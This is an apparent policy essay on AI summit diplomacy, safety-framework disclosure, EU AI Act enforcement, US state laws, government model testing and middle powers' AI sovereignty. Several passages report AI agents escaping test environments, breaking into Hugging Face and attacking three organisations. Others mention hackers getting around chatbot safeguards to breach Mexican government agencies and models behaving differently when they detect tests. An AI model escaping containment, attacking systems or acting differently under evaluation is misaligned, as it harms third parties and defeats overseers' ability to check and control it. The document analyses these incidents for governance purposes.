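Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) found in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* that 24 organisations had reported by late November 2025, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among them. No Chinese company was, because participants had to come from countries that belonged to the OECD or a partner body, or had adopted the OECD's AI principles, and China met none of these conditions.

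Reviewers disagreed about how much the answers revealed. The OECD (2025) concluded from 20 reports that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more secure, and that many were using more sophisticated tests. Bogen and colleagues read all 24, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They found most answers too general to verify. Companies often failed to distinguish current practices from plans, and they described testing programmes without giving error rates or scores. Some of the largest developers, which had the most to report, linked to their own policy documents without making clear how they applied them.

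Part of the problem was that many questions asked only whether a company did something. The two reviews also conflict less than they seem to, because the OECD was summarising what companies had written, which nobody had verified.

The OECD states on its submissions page that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before publishing them, and that companies must leave out anything confidential or sensitive. That restriction is sensible for a public website, but it excludes the details that the Seoul signatories had reserved for "trusted actors". A foreign health ministry can therefore read every report and still not know what a company's newest model can do.

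The OECD (2026) introduced a second version on 28 May 2026. It is simpler for small firms, covers AI agents, and has separate questions for model developers and for companies that only use or adapt models. More than 50 organisations promised to complete it.

By 19 November the OECD had published 35 reports dated 2026, more than in the whole of the first round. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported again. Many of the other organisations that reported have no frontier models, including RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and a South Korean preparatory school. Mistral and Amazon promised in May to use the new version, but the OECD lists no report from Mistral, and Amazon's latest is from October 2025. It also lists none from Meta or xAI in either round. These companies may still report before the Geneva summit.

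The OECD, Japan's communications ministry and the Indian company Infosys helped host a 55-minute session on the framework in New Delhi on 17 February 2026, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*. The subject was discussed at this side event but left out of the summit's closing text, as risk thresholds had been in Paris.

### What must developers tell the European Union?

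The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a legal right to information, which no summit text has given any government. The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. It presumes a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must notify the Commission of such a model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

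These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, postponing its rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 at the earliest, but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

The European Commission can now demand information, ask for access to a model to test it, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines or have a model withdrawn from the EU market. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Commission's AI Office can commission independent evaluations, with access to source code.

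Most large developers plan to comply with the EU's AI Act by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its safety chapter, which resembles the Seoul commitments but adds a regulator, the EU's AI Office. Signatories write a safety framework and, before releasing a model in the EU, send the office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. They must also report serious incidents by set deadlines, such as two days if a model has caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

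*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still comply with the AI Act and show in some other way that it does.

Mistral is a signatory but has no public safety framework. If any of its models counts as a systemic risk, the company should have written one for the AI Office. The office may therefore have the framework that Mistral promised in Seoul to publish, while officials in London and New Delhi do not.

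The main limit of the European system as a source of information for other countries is that governments outside the EU have no right to see developers' full model reports. Developers must give these reports to the AI Office, but under the code they publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce severe risks.

### The first enforcement test

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In both cases AI agents had escaped from a test environment. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face incident under the AI Act. At least one of the new channels for reporting incidents was therefore used before the Commission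 could fine anyone for not reporting them.

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its new powers. Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions, which Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could help it learn what a company has omitted from its answers.

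In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the escapes, with questions more precise than any a summit had put to a developer. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

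A formal case would have to settle whether the AI Act covers the two escapes, since the Act exempts research and both happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still amount to a failure of risk assessment. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagreed in October about whether the Act reached that far.

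The Commission's argument is reasonable because developers must notify it when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, which would make little sense if their duties began only at release. It also seems odd to treat an attack on another company's computers as internal research. But if the exemption covers the escapes, the EU would have a much weaker claim to information about the period before release, when a warning is most useful.

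Regulators need enough staff to use even a clear legal right. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission had asked for 38 more. It also prefers to begin with confidential "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if those fail. Companies may answer faster this way, but outsiders cannot tell whether the dialogues are making progress.

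An open letter to EU leaders, supported by Stuart Russell and others, pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. It asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about test results and computing power (Uuk). So the EU has gone further than the OECD in demanding answers from companies, but it has only begun to verify them.

The EU also faces political pressure. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a separate competition law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". The decision on OpenAI and Anthropic falls within that period.

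### California and New York

California turned the central Seoul promise into a duty under state law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That computing threshold is ten times the one in the EU's presumption, so the main duties may not cover a capable model trained with less computing power.

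Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their tests for catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. A developer covered by the law could not legally release a new frontier model today the way Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Every government can read the public documents, which is an advantage over the European model reports. Companies may black out trade secrets and details that could endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

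California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. State officials may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. The law does not list foreign governments as recipients, and it exempts the reports from public records requests. If an American model disrupted hospitals in Nairobi, California's emergency office might learn of the model's role long before Kenya's health ministry did.

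The law is stronger than the European one in a different respect. Large developers must regularly send the emergency office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. This discloses some of the risks that models pose before release, at least to state officials, without a dispute over what counts as research.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. A fine of that size is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties. Bad publicity may worry companies more than the fine.

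New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its duties are due to begin in January 2027. The same month that Hochul signed the act, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. State legislators have therefore required safety disclosures that the summits did not, despite the federal government's opposition.

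### What do governments learn by testing models themselves?

A government can test a model itself instead of relying on the developer's account. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre tests models for threats to national security, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with companies. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, also told it to guard against unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. The American officials who know most about these models are therefore also expected to resist some of the rules that would require developers to disclose information about them to other governments.

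The centre does publish some results. In September 2025 it released a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The evaluation gave countries whose hospitals or ministries use DeepSeek more specific information than the company had promised to disclose, although it came from China's main rival.

The US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving government agencies access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. In practice the arrangement looks less voluntary. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) points out that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's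 request.

In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported. Other governments therefore cannot easily tell what the agencies test for, let alone what they find. Some secrecy about test results is justified, but there seems to be less reason to keep the framework's rules secret.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science could share some of this knowledge. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were the EU and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, France, Japan and Kenya, but not India. It dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025.

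Members of the network have run joint tests, including exercises in 2025 on whether AI agents leak sensitive data or help with fraud and cyberattacks. They mainly wanted to learn how to test agents consistently across languages and countries, not to judge particular models. That makes the network useful to a small institute that is learning to run such tests. But membership does not oblige the American centre to share what a developer has shown it in confidence, or give Kenya the right to test an unreleased model.

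### Outside assessors inside the companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of the non-profit METR much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study or test AI models. Each works on agreed subjects and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

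This is a clear advance on the 2025 safety frameworks, none of which promised outside evaluators as much freedom to publish. Assessors who can talk to staff and see internal systems may notice things a company would never put in a questionnaire. Their published reports could be the best source for governments abroad on whether a developer follows its own rules.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but its arrangement with METR is weaker. Unlike a bank, Anthropic chose its own examiner. METR can only publish its findings and cannot call on a regulator with the power to punish, as a bank examiner can. A developer that ended such an arrangement after an embarrassing report would be criticized in the press, but the agreement is voluntary and gives governments no way to make the developer continue. The assessors also have no obligation to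 give foreign governments urgent warnings.

### Can published science fill the gap?

The International AI Safety Report gives every government the same account of what scientists know about advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio led both editions. The first appeared on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second on 3 February 2026, shortly before New Delhi.

Thirty countries, including the United States, China, Britain, France and India, nominated experts to advise on the first International AI Safety Report, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD. About 30 countries, including China and Britain, also backed the second report, but TIME reported that the United States had declined to. Backing the report did not commit a government to act on it, yet the United States accepted that minimal role in January 2025, in the first days of Trump's second term, and rejected it a year later. It then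 signed the New Delhi Declaration, which does not mention risk. This suggests that it objected to the subject of risk rather than to international texts in general.

For a ministry with few AI specialists, the report is probably the most useful document to come out of the summit series. It explains which dangers are backed by good evidence and where experts disagree. But its writers work from published research and have no right to see companies' private test results. The first edition described a gap between what AI companies know about their systems and what governments and outside researchers know.

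The second edition added a reason even honest disclosure may mislead. Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a model could behave well for evaluators and differently for users. Governments would then need to know how a company ran its tests as well as the results.

An annual review is also too slow for emergencies. Readers of a review published in February can learn why AI agents are becoming better at hacking, but hospitals would need a separate warning if one escaped in July.

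### What is Switzerland planning for Geneva?

The next AI summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss government set the summit's direction on 12 August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes two priorities. The first is to use AI for innovation, well-being and social progress. The second is to create the conditions for people to develop and use it reliably and responsibly.

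The second priority could include safety disclosure, but nothing in the published outline guarantees it. ICTjournal's account mentions neither the Seoul commitments nor any duty on frontier developers to report their test results. It is also hard to infer much from the word "trust" in the summit's motto, since the hosts in Paris and New Delhi used it too.

Two decisions about the summit's organisation are more encouraging. The Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti to lead it. She ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, so she has long experience of getting governments to cooperate on technical matters. The government also ruled that sponsors may not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political results. That rule matters because AI companies might face awkward questions at the summit, and the government expects to spend only about 6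 million francs on organising it.

Switzerland could invite the Seoul signatories to report on their frameworks in an official session, which neither Paris nor New Delhi did. This would not require negotiating new commitments. Companies that already file reports with the AI Office and publish documents under California law would find it hard to argue that preparing one for Geneva was too much work.

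Pressure for stronger measures is coming from outside the summits. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the signatories of the open letter want the EU to support it. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, EU leaders renewed their push for a global agreement on AI. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, warned that incidents like the Hugging Face attack often cross borders and are likely to happen again. She named the G7, the G20 and the UN as forums for pursuing an agreement, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report.

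## Did the new agenda leave countries without frontier AI less protected?

The new agenda probably left countries without frontier AI slightly less protected. When France and India set aside the companies' safety promises, these countries lost a rare chance to question frontier developers in public. But most of the danger they face comes from things neither host could change, above all that other countries build frontier AI and decide who may use it.

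### The case that it did

The summits were unusual because of who attended. Before Paris, Velasco and colleagues wrote that no other forum concentrated on the most capable AI systems. The G7 and the OECD do not include China. The UN includes nearly every country, but according to the AI Now Institute, a critic of the summits, the company chiefs who attend them "studiously" ignore other governance forums. A Kenyan minister with questions about a new model therefore had only one regular meeting where its developer, the American government and the Chinese government were all present.

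Such a meeting can be useful without producing a treaty. Velasco and colleagues thought the first two summits had strengthened the safety teams inside AI companies, because heads of state were paying attention. The Seoul deadline also led many companies to publish safety frameworks, though new ones stopped appearing once it had passed. A joint review in Paris would have taken France very little effort, since many of the companies were sending people anyway.

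Meanwhile the models improved, and two episodes in 2026 showed how exposed countries without frontier AI were. In the first, a small group of hackers broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026 and took millions of people's records. They used products from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an entry in an OECD incident database, adds that they got around the chatbots' safeguards. A security company publicly described the attack on 24 February, three days after India released the New Delhi Declaration.

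The Mexican hack is good evidence that AI can harm a country that had no part in building it, but weaker evidence that the summits' new agenda left such countries less protected. The hackers used products already on sale, and companies' frameworks reserve their strictest rules for much greater harm, so a review of those frameworks in Paris would probably not have protected the Mexican records.

The second episode fits the argument better. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company feared a wide release would lead to large-scale attacks. It instead gave access to 12 American technology companies and 40 other organisations. POLITICO then spoke to officials at eight European national cybersecurity agencies. Only Germany's agency confirmed it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, according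 to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

Large American banks also got access before European ones (Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say*, 2026). In May, euro-area finance ministers prepared to discuss a model that no EU government could use. A senior official said governments were hearing only rumours about what it could do (The Next Web's *Europe’s finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*).

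In June, foreign users lost access to models they were already using. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States, could use Mythos or its sister model Fable. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A hospital in Lyon or Chennai that relied on Fable would have lost it for almost three weeks, and its government would have had no say in the decision.

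Washington lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the US government on rules for future models, and report malicious activity to it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports that the department can reimpose the restrictions, and that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". So by the summer of 2026 the Trump administration was itself demanding safety disclosure from a frontier developer, but it did not ask for other governments to receive that disclosure.

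### The case that it did not

Defenders of the new agenda can reply that countries without frontier AI never had the protection they are said to have lost. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) points out that the earlier summits were not meant to produce binding standards either. IAPS, a think tank that works on AI security, regrets the retreat from the Seoul commitments in its *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* but concedes that their practical effect was limited. The reply is mostly right, but these countries did lose the prospect of turning weak promises into better ones.

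Legitimacy matters because a government has little reason to enforce standards that a small group of countries wrote without it. Fewer than thirty governments agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). DFRLab credits the New Delhi summit with putting African, Asian and Latin American countries at the centre for the first time.

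Attending the summits did not guarantee influence, though. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes how civil society groups were missing from the main discussions on the day the technology chiefs spoke. The only all-women panel, which raised this problem, was held in a distant room in the last slot of the last day. The summits could also have invited more participants without narrowing the agenda. The theft of Mexico's records suggests that governments outside the original group have many questions for developers too.

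**Skills and access.** Britain's experience with Mythos supports the view that a country can protect itself by being good at testing. No British law required Anthropic to hand over the model, but the AI Security Institute still tested it early. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute had already acted on the results. The institute had £100 million of public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and had run at least 16 earlier tests.

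The EU had an AI law, but its AI Office was struggling to hire and could not yet enforce it. Laura Caroli, who had helped to draft the law, told POLITICO that the EU was sidelined because Anthropic had not released Mythos on the European market.

Britain's institute also helped other countries a little by publishing its assessment for any government to read. The institute found a significant leap in ability, but could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems.

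But Britain built this expertise in 2023 because it was worried about frontier AI, a concern that the Paris summit sidelined, so its advantage is an odd argument for the new agenda. The institute's access also did not extend to the rest of the country. At the end of May, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that British banks had still not worked out how to get access to Mythos. He argued that the spillovers were too big for a "single sort of national approach", according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers.

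Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that watches for threats to the financial system. Anthropic agreed to brief it on the dangers Mythos could pose to banks, according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026). This supports the defenders' case, because a frontier developer was willing to inform an international body about risks without a summit. But the briefing concerned one model and one industry, and Anthropic agreed to it only after European banks had complained about being shut out.

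Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment makes the most radical objection, that states without frontier developers have so little influence over them that it hardly matters what a summit discusses. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (2026), he argues that AI safety groups' attempts to steer American and Chinese developers through middle powers, using domestic laws, lobbying and UN appeals, are failing.

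The EU's big market gives it some power, but he expects that if a developer finds a rule too annoying, it will ask the US government for help, and the US will threaten retaliation. He would rather these groups help middle powers build defences at home, because criminals are likely to target those countries' rich and poorly prepared populations early.

Leicht's scepticism about steering American development is hard to fault. But asking developers for information is a much smaller request, and California already makes them publish some of it. The EU has also done better than he predicted. OpenAI reported its models' attack on Hugging Face under the AI Act, and in December the Commission was preparing formal investigations. If the Commission backs down under American pressure, Leicht will have been right on the most important point.

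His alternative also depends on disclosure. A health ministry that wants to defend its hospitals will find it hard to decide what to fix first if it has heard only rumours about what the newest models can do.

The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, thinks middle powers have more leverage than Leicht suggests. It argues that so many countries contribute to producing AI that no single power can control it. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, is the world's largest supplier of the machines that print chips. Leicht agrees that such countries have real leverage but calls using it "economically suicidal". No country is likely to halt the world's chip production to obtain a test report from OpenAI.

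### Would a safety-centred Paris summit have secured more disclosure?

An agenda focused on safety would probably have won nothing more from Washington. Trump had been president for three weeks when the Paris summit opened. His negotiators reportedly wanted no mention of existential risk, and then refused to sign a text that did not mention it. *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, an essay Leicht wrote the month after the summit, argues that this was likely to last because American politicians can change how their companies behave by passing a law at home, so they need very little from other countries.

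Chatham House similarly sees no incentive for the United States to restrain an industry it leads. A tougher French text might have pleased Britain, which officially complained that the text was weak on security, but the United States, whose signature mattered most, would still not have signed.

France had a better chance with the companies. They had made the Seoul commitments themselves, and France did not need any government's signature to ask about their progress. Macron could have given each company ten minutes on the official programme to report, published a list of which ones had met the deadline, or kept the early draft's promise to monitor progress.

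The likely result would have been an official record, some embarrassment in Paris for Mistral, a French company, and perhaps one or two of the missing frameworks later. Google eventually answered questions about who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that persistent public questioning can work.

The gains also might not have lasted. Several developers later weakened their promises to pause even though outsiders were watching closely. Vance's objections in Paris to foreign demands on American companies would have given developers an excuse to say less. A good session in Paris also seems unlikely to have given a German agency access to Mythos fourteen months later, or to have stopped the Commerce Department from switching it off.

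France chose its summit's five topics and scheduled no official session on the frameworks. India chose not to push for the word "safety" and did not ask the Seoul signatories to report. The hosts were responsible for those decisions, but not for the American election, the location of the developers or the commercial race between them.

The summits might have lost some of their focus on safety anyway. Leicht thinks Britain lost control of the series once more governments began to care about AI and no longer wanted to follow Britain's particular interest in safety, though he also says the French took the subject "off the table entirely".

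India had less freedom than France, because by 2026 the United States had already declined to sign one summit text. But India could have asked the companies for a progress report without putting it in the Declaration, so wanting an American signature does not explain why it never asked for the report.

### "Plan B"

In New Delhi, several leaders were more interested in having their own AI than in learning about other countries' AI. Trump had recently threatened to take Greenland, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Nolan that many of his American colleagues did not understand how much the threat had changed things for Europe. Yoshua Bengio said in Nolan's article that it was fine to rely on a trustworthy partner, but that a country whose partner looks untrustworthy should "be preparing Plan B". He did not want two powers to each control part of the world.

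Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, made the practical version of this argument when he warned of a "turn-on and turn-off button". His company sells the alternative, but events in June showed that the danger he described was real.

IAPS reports that President Macron praised India for developing small language models that run on smartphones, and said that Europe and India "chose independence, and both were right". The Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, wanted countries other than the United States and China to own their own AI and form something like a bloc, according to ThePrint's *In Delhi for AI Summit, Dutch PM Schoof calls for global collaboration* (2026).

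No coalition of middle powers emerged. Nolan found that people who had hoped for one enjoyed the conversations but were unimpressed by the results. The Future of Life Institute (2026) had expected an action plan for a "CERN for AI", a publicly funded laboratory that a group of states would run together, but the Declaration does not include such a plan.

One difficulty is that the governments wanted different things. IAPS distinguishes India's wish to build its own technology from France's wish to avoid depending on a few powerful companies. Kratsios had a different idea of sovereignty from both, in which countries would buy American technology.

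### Does owning more AI reduce exposure to someone else's?

Whether the new agenda left countries without frontier AI less protected depends on the danger. Ownership helps a great deal against the risk that a supplier will leave, but hardly at all against a criminal using a foreign chatbot.

| Danger | Data centres at home | Models at home | Skilled testers and good cyber defences |
|---|---|---|---|
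| A foreign supplier cuts off access | Helps only if there is a model to run in them | Helps, if the model is good enough | Little help |
| A foreign model works badly in local languages | No help | Helps | Can find the problem but not fix it |
| Criminals attack with a foreign model | No help | May give defenders a tool | Helps |
| Nobody knows what a new foreign model can do | No help | Little help | Helps, if the developer gives access |

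Even the first row is more complicated than it looks. Sarvam, one of India's best-known AI companies, built Sarvam-M by further training an open model from Mistral, according to GIGA (2026), a German research institute. India can keep and adapt that copy whatever Mistral does next. But if Sarvam wants a stronger base model and cannot train one itself, it will again depend on a foreign company.

A second-rate national model could make matters worse. *The Delhi Gap* (Leicht, 2026) describes the danger of "fake sovereignty", in which governments spend years on models that never reach the frontier and neglect to secure access to the ones that do. If a ministry then required hospitals to use the national model, they could be defending themselves with weaker tools than their attackers have. This is a serious objection to buying national AI out of pride, but the essay gives too little weight to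 the risk that access could be cut off, which became real less than four months later.

The ambitious answer is for countries to build a frontier model together. Leicht recommends this to a group of allied democracies in a podcast interview that Reed summarises, and estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years. His recommendation is hard to reconcile with *The Delhi Gap*, where he assumed that middle powers could not build frontier AI, unless he thinks they could build it jointly but not individually.

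Building their own model would cost the governments $125 billion a year, more than the total of France's summit pledges, and they could not agree on a laboratory in New Delhi. If they succeeded, they would have a tool that Washington could not switch off and something to trade for information. They could still be attacked with an American or Chinese model, and other countries would have one more model to worry about.

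More modest plans seem to offer better value. Brookings considers complete independence infeasible for most countries and proposes "managed interdependence", in which a country identifies where it depends on others and finds a second supplier for whatever matters most. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), published after the June order, still advised against trying to match the two leading countries or cutting ties with them.

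Chatham House suggests that countries offer frontier companies some specialised capability in return for guaranteed long-term access. Such a contract would help if a company changed its prices or decided to end access. It would not have helped in June, because Anthropic could not lawfully have honoured it. An effective guarantee would therefore also need the American government's agreement.

### Could the summits be repaired?

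Most of the detailed ideas come from Velasco and colleagues, who published them before Paris.

The proposed small secretariat would stay in place from one summit to the next, work alongside each host's staff, and keep track of what companies had promised. But hosts would still have the final say over what their summit produced, so France and India could have ignored the secretariat's list of promises. A secretariat with real power would take away the freedom that makes leaders want to host, and Washington would probably oppose it.

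One proposal is a smaller safety track, in which countries with advanced AI, relevant expertise or serious regulation would discuss frontier models with the leading companies, while the host ran a second, open track on topics of its choice. India could then have held its summit on access without giving up the discussion of severe risks. But under the suggested criteria, Kenya would probably be left out of the safety track, even though the models discussed there could disrupt its hospitals. A few rotating seats for countries that only use frontier AI would reduce this problem, but they would also make the group larger and its members more cautious about what they said.

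A standing review would have ministers and technical experts meet between summits to check progress on earlier promises, while the previous, current and next hosts coordinated the agenda. This comes closest to restoring what was lost after Seoul. The objection is that reviewers with no right to inspect anything would mostly collect companies' descriptions of themselves, as the OECD already does. Companies might also promise less next time if they expected a public review.

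Even so, it is the best of the three because it requires no new promises and no agreement about what AI will become. In February 2025, establishing that eight of the twenty companies had no framework would have taken an afternoon.

Chatham House objects to all such plans because it thinks better-designed summits cannot overcome rivalry between great powers or governments' desire for growth. It expects binding rules only after a disaster, just as Chernobyl led to international norms on nuclear safety and the 2008 crash led to stricter rules for banks. Leicht also expects hurried deals during a crisis, and wants experts to have short, practical proposals ready for late-night emergency meetings.

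They may well be right about binding rules, but a review of voluntary promises is a much smaller step. Chatham House itself warns that rules made after a crisis will be bad if nobody has prepared. Officials who had met the developers every year and knew whom to call would have an advantage when a crisis began.
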